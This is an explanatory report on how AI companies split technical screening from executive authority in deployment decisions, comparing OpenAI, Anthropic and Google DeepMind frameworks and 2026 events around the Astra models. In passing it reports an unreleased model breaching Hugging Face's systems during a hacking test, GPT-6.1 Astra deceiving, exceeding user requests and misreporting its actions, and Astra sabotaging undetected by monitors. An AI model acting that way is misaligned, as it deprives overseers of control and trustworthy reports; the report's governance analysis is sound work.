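# Splitting technical and political authority in decisions to deploy risky AI systems

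## What it means to divide a deployment decision in two

Deploying an AI system means making it available for use. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new ones for dangerous abilities before deploying them, and the decision that follows commonly has two stages. Specialists first judge how dangerous the system is and whether its safeguards suffice. A chief executive, a board of directors or a government then decides whether to go ahead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that companies' published safety policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company. No two policies are alike, though, and they can differ on who may overrule whom.

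### Deployment starts before release

Public release is the most familiar kind of deployment. A company may open a chatbot to customers, sell other firms access to a model that runs on the company's own servers, or publish the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

Use begins before public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. The internal version can also be more dangerous than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of "helpful-only" models, which companies build to comply with any request and use for research.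 An internal research system may also be able to run code on company servers and change live products, which a public chatbot cannot do.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026. A decision procedure that began at public release would have started too late to cover the test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, and acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of internal development and testing grow with a model's abilities.

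The law is less settled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, addresses internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that it doesn't define terms that trigger its requirements, such as "extensively". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release.

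One system may therefore need several deployment decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A later change, such as publishing the weights of a model that customers could previously only query, can also call for a new decision.

### Catastrophic harm, thresholds and residual risk

Most of what can go wrong with an AI product is not catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. From here on, this report uses "catastrophic" in that sense.

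Legislators have set a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, uses a similar threshold. OpenAI therefore works with two definitions at once, and their financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. A cyberattack that shut a region's hospitals for a week might meet one definition but not the other.

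OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the harm it could cause is large enough, has a plausible causal path, can be measured, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research currently qualify.

For each of these areas, the company fixes in advance the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The company requires safeguards before release for models that reach the lower "High" threshold, and during development as well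 for those that reach Critical.

A threshold concerns what a system can do, while residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A system that is very good at hacking but reliably refuses to help criminals may leave less residual risk than a mediocre one that helps anyone.

Testing can't measure either one exactly. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may reveal more. In August 2026, early results for its new model, Astra, were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it tightened security on that possibility alone.

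### The two stages and the powers they share

The technical screen is the stage where specialists assess a system's dangers and safeguards and report a finding or a recommendation. The final decision-maker is the person or body that then decides whether to deploy the system and is accountable for that decision.

Political authority, in this sense, is the power to weigh a risk against benefits for other people, whether an executive, a board or a government holds it. Testers can report that a system's safeguards stopped 95 of 100 attempts at misuse, but their results can't settle whether the other five are tolerable given the system's benefits. That is a judgment about how much danger some people should bear so that others may gain. Many of the people who would bear the danger are not customers or shareholders, and nobody asked them. A chief executive who accepts the risk on their behalf is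 making the same kind of decision as a minister who licenses a dam above a town, but has not stood for election. Much of the disagreement is about whether executives, boards and governments all hold this power legitimately.

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question, because the decision contains at least seven powers and an organization can hand each of them to someone different:

- Setting the threshold. Whoever writes "many hardened systems" where "any hardened system" would have done has already settled some future cases.
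- Measuring, which includes choosing the tests and judging how far to trust them.
- Recommending a course of action. A recommendation obliges nobody, though ignoring one may be embarrassing later.
- Vetoing, that is, stopping a deployment in a way that the other stage cannot set aside.
- Approving. The holder of a veto must act to stop a release, whereas the holder of a power of approval must act to allow one.
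- Reversing a decision that someone else has already taken.
- Appointing and dismissing the screeners. This power can hollow out the rest: a veto is worth little if the executive it annoys can replace its holder.

Any division of these powers also needs a default rule for cases where the stages reach different conclusions or one reaches none. Organizations choose different defaults for different purposes. When OpenAI's internal monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For deployment decisions, OpenAI's default is the opposite, and leadership may decide without hearing from its safety advisers.

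### One model under three arrangements

In an invented example, a company has finished training a model that it suspects has dangerous hacking abilities. In tests, the model broke into four of twenty well-defended systems without help, and the safeguards blocked 95% of the malicious requests that testers devised. The screen's best estimate is a 5% chance that releasing the model now would lead to a catastrophe that three more months of work on the safeguards would prevent, though its members' individual estimates range from 1% to 15%. The screen recommends waiting.

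The chief executive reads the same report and wants to release the model. Hospitals and power companies are asking for it so they can find flaws in their own systems before criminals do, and a competitor is only a few months behind.

If the screen can only advise, the executive releases the model. This is an override, a final decision against the screen's recommendation. An executive can also override the screen by holding back a model it has cleared. If each stage has a veto, the model is not released, and the executive can only resubmit it with better safeguards. Under approval with later reversal, the executive releases the model, but the board reviews the file, agrees with the screen, and orders a withdrawal two weeks later.

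The effect of that withdrawal depends on how the company released the model. If it runs on the company's servers, engineers can cut off access within minutes, but they can't cut off access to weights the company has already published. In both cases, attackers keep whatever they learned during the two weeks.

The three arrangements diverge again when the facts of the case change:

| Arrangement | Screen objects, executive wants release | Screen clears the model, executive objects | Screen has no verdict by launch day |
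|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Release | No release | Release, if the executive chooses |
| Two vetoes | No release | No release | Depends on the default: no release if both must approve, release if silence counts as consent |
| Approval with later reversal | Release, then withdrawal if the board sides with the screen | No release, unless the board can also order one | Release, and the board reviews it without a finding to go on |

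The last column is the easiest for rule-writers to neglect. Testing can run late, and launch dates do not always move to allow for it. If a veto lapses on launch day, the executive has a reason to set the date early.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false approval means releasing a system that is too dangerous, and a false refusal means blocking one that is safe enough. Any procedure will produce some of each. Adding a stage changes the mix, and how much and in which direction depend on error rates.

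Suppose the catastrophe in the invented case would cost $300 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition. A 5% chance of it is an expected loss of $15 billion. Waiting three months is then the better choice if the delay costs the company and its customers $3 billion, but not if it costs them $30 billion. The range of the screeners' estimates matters as much, because the expected loss is $3 billion at 1% and $45 billion at 15%. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release, because they differ on the probability of catastrophe or the cost of delay.

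Expected losses, however, don't capture whether a mistake can be reversed. A company that wrongly waits in July can still release the system in October, when it will know more, but wrongly releasing it may cause deaths that nothing learned later can undo. Averaging gains and losses makes sense for someone who will face many such decisions, but a large enough catastrophe leaves its victims with no later gains to offset the loss. This is the main reason to accept many false refusals to avoid one false approval.

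Irreversibility is a strong reason to refuse a release, but it has limits, because delay can also do irreversible harm. If criminals shut down a hospital through a flaw that the model would have found, the resulting deaths cannot be undone either. A refusal also protects the public only to the extent that other developers refuse too. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, on condition that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

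Real decisions also have options between yes and no, as with OpenAI's Astra. *Path to Astra*, which the company published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it now judged them sufficient. In one set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model generally two days later, but initially limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The extra checks can still cause false refusals on a small scale, since the company warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending their own networks.

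OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers told it to, could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors noticing. Separate alignment tests found that it was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized limits. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the results were mixed, so somebody still had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

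### Where people disagree

There are four main views on who should make the final decision. The first is that experts should advise and an executive who is accountable for the result should decide. The second is that a technical finding of excessive danger should bind the decision-maker, so that no commercial or political reason can outweigh it. The third is that an independent board should decide, because executives stand to profit from a release. The fourth is that only a government may accept a catastrophic risk on the public's behalf.

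The choice among them depends largely on four disputed questions. One is whether specialists can state how dangerous a system is without implicitly judging how much danger is acceptable. Another is whether a second stage catches the first one's errors or adds its own. The third is whether warnings reach the decision-maker in time and in a usable form. The last is what to learn from cases where public authorities overruled their technical advisers.

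## The view that experts should advise and an accountable executive should decide

OpenAI's procedure closely follows this view. Specialists test a model, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. Supporters of this arrangement argue that deciding whether to release a model is a different job from measuring its dangers, so they can hold this view without believing that executives understand AI risk better than specialists do.

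### The case for executive control

A technical screen isn't built to weigh the benefits of a release. When SAG assesses a deployment, OpenAI has it consider the model's abilities, the harm they could cause, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose, but not the benefits. The company plainly thinks there are some. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August post that first warned about Astra's hacking ability, also argued that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In the invented case, hospitals want the model for that purpose, but the screen's report doesn't estimate how three more months without it would harm them.

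Somebody has to make that estimate and weigh it against the danger. The screeners could do it, but the company hired them for their knowledge of malware or viruses, which gives them no special insight into what hospitals need. Also, once the screeners start weighing danger against customers' needs, the executive no longer receives an estimate of the danger alone.

Screeners with the final say would also probably lean toward refusal, because they would be blamed for clearing a model that caused a disaster, while hardly anyone would trace a hospital death to a security tool that arrived three months late. Some lean toward refusal is right when the harms could be catastrophic and irreversible, but deciding how much requires weighing risks and benefits, and supporters of executive control want that decision made by someone who has to answer for both.

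Supporters of this view also argue that a single decision-maker has more trouble avoiding blame. If a committee of eight approves a release that goes wrong, each member can blame the other seven. A chief executive who overruled a written warning can't do that. The board can dismiss the executive, and a court can demand an explanation under oath. This argument assumes that outsiders can find out who decided, and against what advice.

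Giving the executive the decision also prevents a committee of experts from blocking a release through delay. Someone can always propose another evaluation with better tools, so testing an AI system has no natural end. If the committee must finish before a release can go ahead, it can block the release by never finishing, without having to say no or defend a refusal.

The case for executive control is strongest as a claim about how to divide power inside a company, within whatever limits the law sets. It doesn't show that a company should have the last word over everyone else. OpenAI itself argued in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI innovation.

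### How OpenAI reaches a decision

The procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and existing models whose conditions of use change so much that the old safety reports no longer fit. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes some decisions itself early in the process. It settles doubtful cases about what is covered and approves the company's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm.

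Staff first run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. They send SAG a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to read them. SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

SAG is supposed to consider all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the scores alone don't decide the matter. The invented model, for example, broke into four of twenty well-defended systems. One route to the Critical threshold for hacking requires success against "many" such systems, and no test can determine whether four of twenty counts as many.

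If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each and how well they work, the residual risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence. SAG then has three options:

- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
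- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

OpenAI also asks SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. For the invented model, SAG might therefore suggest giving vetted hospitals and power companies access three months before everyone else.

The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and so holds political authority alone.

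Leadership can also decide without hearing from SAG at all. OpenAI says this is so that "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The clause matters most for the second of SAG's options, because the group could otherwise keep requesting evaluations until the executive gave up. But the clause sets no condition, such as a missed deadline, for proceeding without SAG. As written, an executive may bypass the group whether it is stalling, halfway through an honest investigation, or yet to start.

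The board oversees leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. The board can also reverse a decision or order a different course.

The rule that High-capability models need safeguards before release restrains the executive less than it first appears to. SAG is responsible for judging whether the safeguards suffice, but leadership may approve or reject its recommendations. An executive who wants to release the invented model can therefore do so without breaking the rule, by disagreeing with SAG and concluding that blocking 95% of malicious requests is sufficient. Leadership also decides whether to change the framework itself, after SAG reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

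OpenAI keeps a record of SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not SAG's recommendation. An outsider could read everything OpenAI promises to disclose about a launch and still not know whether the chief executive had overruled the experts. This weakens the accountability argument, because it's hard to hold someone to account for an override that nobody outside the company can see. Publishing the recommendation with the decision, redacted where necessary, would fix most of this problem with few drawbacks.

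### What changed after 2023

The executive has had the final say since the first version of the framework, from December 2023, which made the chief executive or a delegate the default decision-maker (OpenAI, 2023). That version also included the filibuster clause in almost the same words. The arrangements around the executive's power have since changed.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
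| Limit on release | Risk after safeguards must be "medium" or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Choice of SAG's members and chair | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Documents without having to ask, and a monthly report from a dedicated Preparedness team | "Visibility into processes", and whatever reports it requires |
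| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties evaluate the model if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and a suitable evaluation is feasible |

The first row drew the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, and that the new policy divided experts, several of whom praised the company for publishing the update at all. OpenAI explained that the "low" and "medium" levels had no practical role in how it applied the framework.

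The old limit probably constrained executives less than it appeared to. Changes to a model's risk score followed the same procedure as other decisions, in which SAG made a recommendation and leadership made the final decision. An executive who could not release a "high" model could still decide that the right score was "medium". A fixed limit does have one advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", because moving a model from one labelled category to another is a visible change that a board or a journalist can ask about.

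The other three rows matter more for this view because the changes they show gave the executive slightly more control over who advises, what the board sees without asking, and when outsiders can check the work. The board kept its formal power to reverse decisions, but under the 2025 text it has to know which reports to ask for.

On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would revise its April 2025 framework and that it needed an approach extending beyond it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's 2025 restructuring, pointed out in September that the April 2025 text was still in force, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year. The text also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't describe the company's current legal form or the SSC's current powers. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier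 AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By then, OpenAI had released Astra under a decision procedure that was 17 months old.

### SAG in the Frontier Governance Framework

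SAG has a much smaller role in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for legal compliance, which mostly covers models released externally. Under the 2025 procedure, SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, though leadership can then disagree. OpenAI assigns it neither task in the newer document. The company must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and SAG's recommendations inform that justification. Outside experts may help SAG assess a deployment. SAG is also one of seven parties that can propose amendments, including the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, and the legal department runs the amendment process.

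The document also does not name a person who accepts the risk. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It refers readers back to the 2025 procedure for details of who decides.

Not For Private Gain called the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. Its concern is that duties found only in the old framework may carry less weight, because a company can face penalties under SB 53 for failing to follow the framework it adopts to comply with that law. In the announcement, however, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. These accounts are compatible, since SAG kept its job inside the company in May 2026, but the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators doesn't spell out that job. The Preparedness Framework does, and leadership can change it.

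### Two signatures at Anthropic, councils at Google DeepMind

Anthropic divided the executive's power differently. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, took the post. Staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, much as at OpenAI, and the two officials made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

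Requiring a second signature gives the safety official more leverage than SAG has, because the chief executive can't provide both signatures. Having two signers instead of one makes blame only slightly harder to assign. The requirement to inform the board beforehand gives directors a chance to object while the model is still on the company's servers, which a power to reverse the decision doesn't guarantee.

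Google DeepMind moved further away from having a single executive decide. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body judged the written safety case adequate. The company's examples of such bodies included its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Management still controls the decision, since the councils belong to the company. But this arrangement loses the advantage that supporters of executive control value most, because outsiders could identify only the council that accepted the risk, not a person.

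### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. The model was due in October, following the release of GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would carry out without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

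Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on whether it stayed within its authorization and the other on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the release was cancelled because the model had missed the company's safety standards.

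OpenAI's 2025 procedure takes deception into account, although deception is not one of the dangerous capabilities for which OpenAI sets thresholds. When a model has High or Critical capabilities, the Safeguards Report must also address the danger that the model will cause harm without a criminal directing it. Staff can argue, for instance, that the model reliably follows instructions or that it shows minimal signs of deception. OpenAI lists lying to a user as evidence against the first claim. A direct successor to a model rated Critical for hacking would presumably need such a report, and the test results Jain described would have undercut both arguments. If SAG reviewed the model, the natural choice would have been its third option, finding the safeguards insufficient.

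The public record doesn't show whether that happened or which body decided on the cancellation, which OpenAI presented as the company's decision. SAG may have recommended against release and the chief executive may have agreed. The chief executive may have stopped a model that SAG was prepared to clear, or Jain's staff may have withdrawn it before SAG produced a finding. The SSC may also have intervened. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay on two earlier occasions. OpenAI had been just as vague in its August warning about Astra, where it attributed the conclusion only to "we", although the company's own procedure assigns that finding to SAG.

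The episode shows that OpenAI will at least sometimes give up a scheduled launch when a model does badly on safety tests. This counts against the simplest criticism of executive control, that a company under commercial pressure will release whatever it has built.

This case is weak evidence about the harder question of what an executive does when the screen counts against a release but the business case favors it. Here both may well have counted against release. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so business customers would have had their own reasons to avoid it. OpenAI also had other models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. A better test would be a model that served its customers extremely well and endangered mainly other people, like the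 one in the invented case. If a chief executive had released such a model over SAG's objection, the launch might have looked like any other to outsiders.

### Screeners whom the executive appoints

Leadership appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair rotates and makes any final decision the group needs to make, so a chief executive who wanted friendlier advice would have to replace only one person, and could wait for the next rotation to do it. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including staff time for further work on safeguards.

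Supporters of executive control can reasonably reply to part of this that advisers don't need the independence of judges. Heads of government choose their own advisers, and a leader who picks flatterers loses information and then takes the blame for the result. Yearly rotation also has an innocent purpose. OpenAI says it brings in fresh perspectives while allowing some continuity.

The reply holds for mistakes that would hurt the executive, who has good reason to want honest advice about a flaw that would drive away customers or crash the company's servers. It holds less well for a small chance of a very large harm to strangers. If the invented model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, then in 19 cases out of 20 an executive who ignores the warning gets the revenue and looks decisive, and so may prefer not to have the warning in writing.

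In August 2026 a dispute broke out over the people who produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin thought that no single team could now see the whole picture.

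An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the reply on August 18 and admitted that it should have sought comment first. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

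The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both say that different senior people handle different dangers, but they differ on whether this still amounts to a team. That label matters less than who puts the evidence together and who receives it. In 2023 a dedicated team wrote a monthly report for SAG, leadership and the board. The April 2025 procedure doesn't assign that job to any team. According to OpenAI, Jain now brings the separate findings together. One capable manager can combine three sets of findings, but the board then has fewer people to ask about a danger that the manager has played down.

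The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about six weeks after this dispute, and Jain explained the decision. So after the reorganization, whatever its proper name, the company could still act on bad test results. It remains unclear whether the same staff could get the company to act on an unwelcome finding if the chief executive wanted to launch.

OpenAI has since tried a different remedy, which leaves the executive's appointees in place and lets outsiders check their work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication of results.

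Outside assessors make it harder for a company to hide a weak safety case, and they don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. Assessing a model doesn't give them the power to stop its release, and supporters of executive control would say it shouldn't. If assessors publish a warning before launch, an executive who goes ahead anyway is easier to hold accountable, because everyone can read what the executive chose to override. If they publish months later, the public learns what the executive knew only after the risk has been taken.

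## The view that a technical finding should bind the decision-maker

OpenAI's internal assessors can warn the chief executive about a model, but the chief executive can still release it. Supporters of a binding finding want the release to stop, whatever the business case, if the technical screen shows that the model is too dangerous or if the model exceeds a limit the company set in advance.

### Why a finding should be enough to stop a release

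The argument rests on the decision-maker's position, so it applies even to someone honest and well informed. By the time a chief executive decides whether to launch a model, the company has paid to train it, customers are asking for it and a rival may be close behind. An executive who would have agreed a year earlier that a 5% chance of catastrophe was far too high may now notice that the 5% is a rough estimate, that testers tend to be cautious, and that three months is a long time to wait. Each of these thoughts may be true, but they all favor launching, and they occur to the executive just when the launch is due.

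One remedy is for a company to fix its threshold before anyone knows which model will cross it or how much money that model would make, when the temptation is weaker. This also answers the complaint from supporters of executive control that a screen isn't built to weigh benefits. The executive or the board weighs the benefits and exercises political authority when adopting the threshold. After that, the screen is needed only to determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

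A company can bind itself by giving a veto to a technical official or committee. It can also adopt a rule of the form "if a model crosses this threshold, stop until these safeguards exist".

The company in the invented case might have adopted a rule that any model able to break into three or more of the twenty test systems stays unreleased until its safeguards block 99% of malicious requests. The model broke into four and its safeguards blocked 95%, so the rule would prevent its release without anyone having to persuade the chief executive. Under a veto, the head of the screen would have to personally stop a launch that hospitals are asking for, on the basis of a 5% estimate when colleagues' estimates range from 1% to 15%.

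An official needs some nerve to veto a deployment, and a binding rule removes that need. But a rule covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. OpenAI had no capability threshold for deception when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be deceptive. An official with a veto could have stopped the model for that reason alone.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-known rule of this kind was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund call it the first framework of its type and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

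The commitment to pause was less explicit than its reputation suggests. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a duty to pause if those measures were missing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version, refers to "implied unilateral commitments", though others think the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

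The policy also had an escape clause. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Version 2, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic also invested significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This condition was much easier to meet, because competitors with weaker safeguards are ordinary in a competitive market, while an emergency on the scale that version 1 described might never happen.

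The rule did have effects while it lasted. Anthropic put a lot of work into a package of protections called ASL-3, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to have them. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security part of the package, which no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

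The same log contains a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed in one area to design its tests to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. These lapses are small and Anthropic disclosed them itself. But the company wrote the rule, applied it and judged its own compliance, so it also settled every doubtful point.

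Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, but security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it would be without a policy.

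Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, competitors would not stop, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Second, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

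The weeks before the change illustrate the incentive problem. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage despite finding that it had not crossed the old threshold. Still, its models were close to a threshold that would impose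 a demanding requirement, and its staff could no longer say with confidence whether they had crossed it.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to view it more favorably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. The old commitment made it embarrassing to launch without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have signaled credibly that the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high and then launching anyway won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, they think Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it is.

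On the other side, they think Anthropic had three options when it couldn't meet its own standard. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment on paper and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each release added little risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why, which they prefer. They also value the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which cover some internal models and give its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic still largely assesses itself, though, because outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. A later version of the policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review.

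Williams and Freund's preference for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never likely to keep its promise to pause. They had doubted that it ever would, although many people took the commitment to be binding. Their preference is a weaker argument against binding rules in general. A rule that applied to every developer at once would remove Anthropic's first reason for retreating, but developers would still have an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

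### Astra and the duty to halt

OpenAI's framework has contained a stopping rule from the start. In the 2023 version, OpenAI barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, when a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified these conditions for resuming development when it published that version, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold.

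Astra was the first model to test this:

- After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI attributed its slowdown as a whole both to the breach and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.
- On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown as something the framework required.
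- On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. Smaller-scale training continued. The company estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored.
- On August 28, the company restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
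- On September 1, it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On September 3, it released the model.

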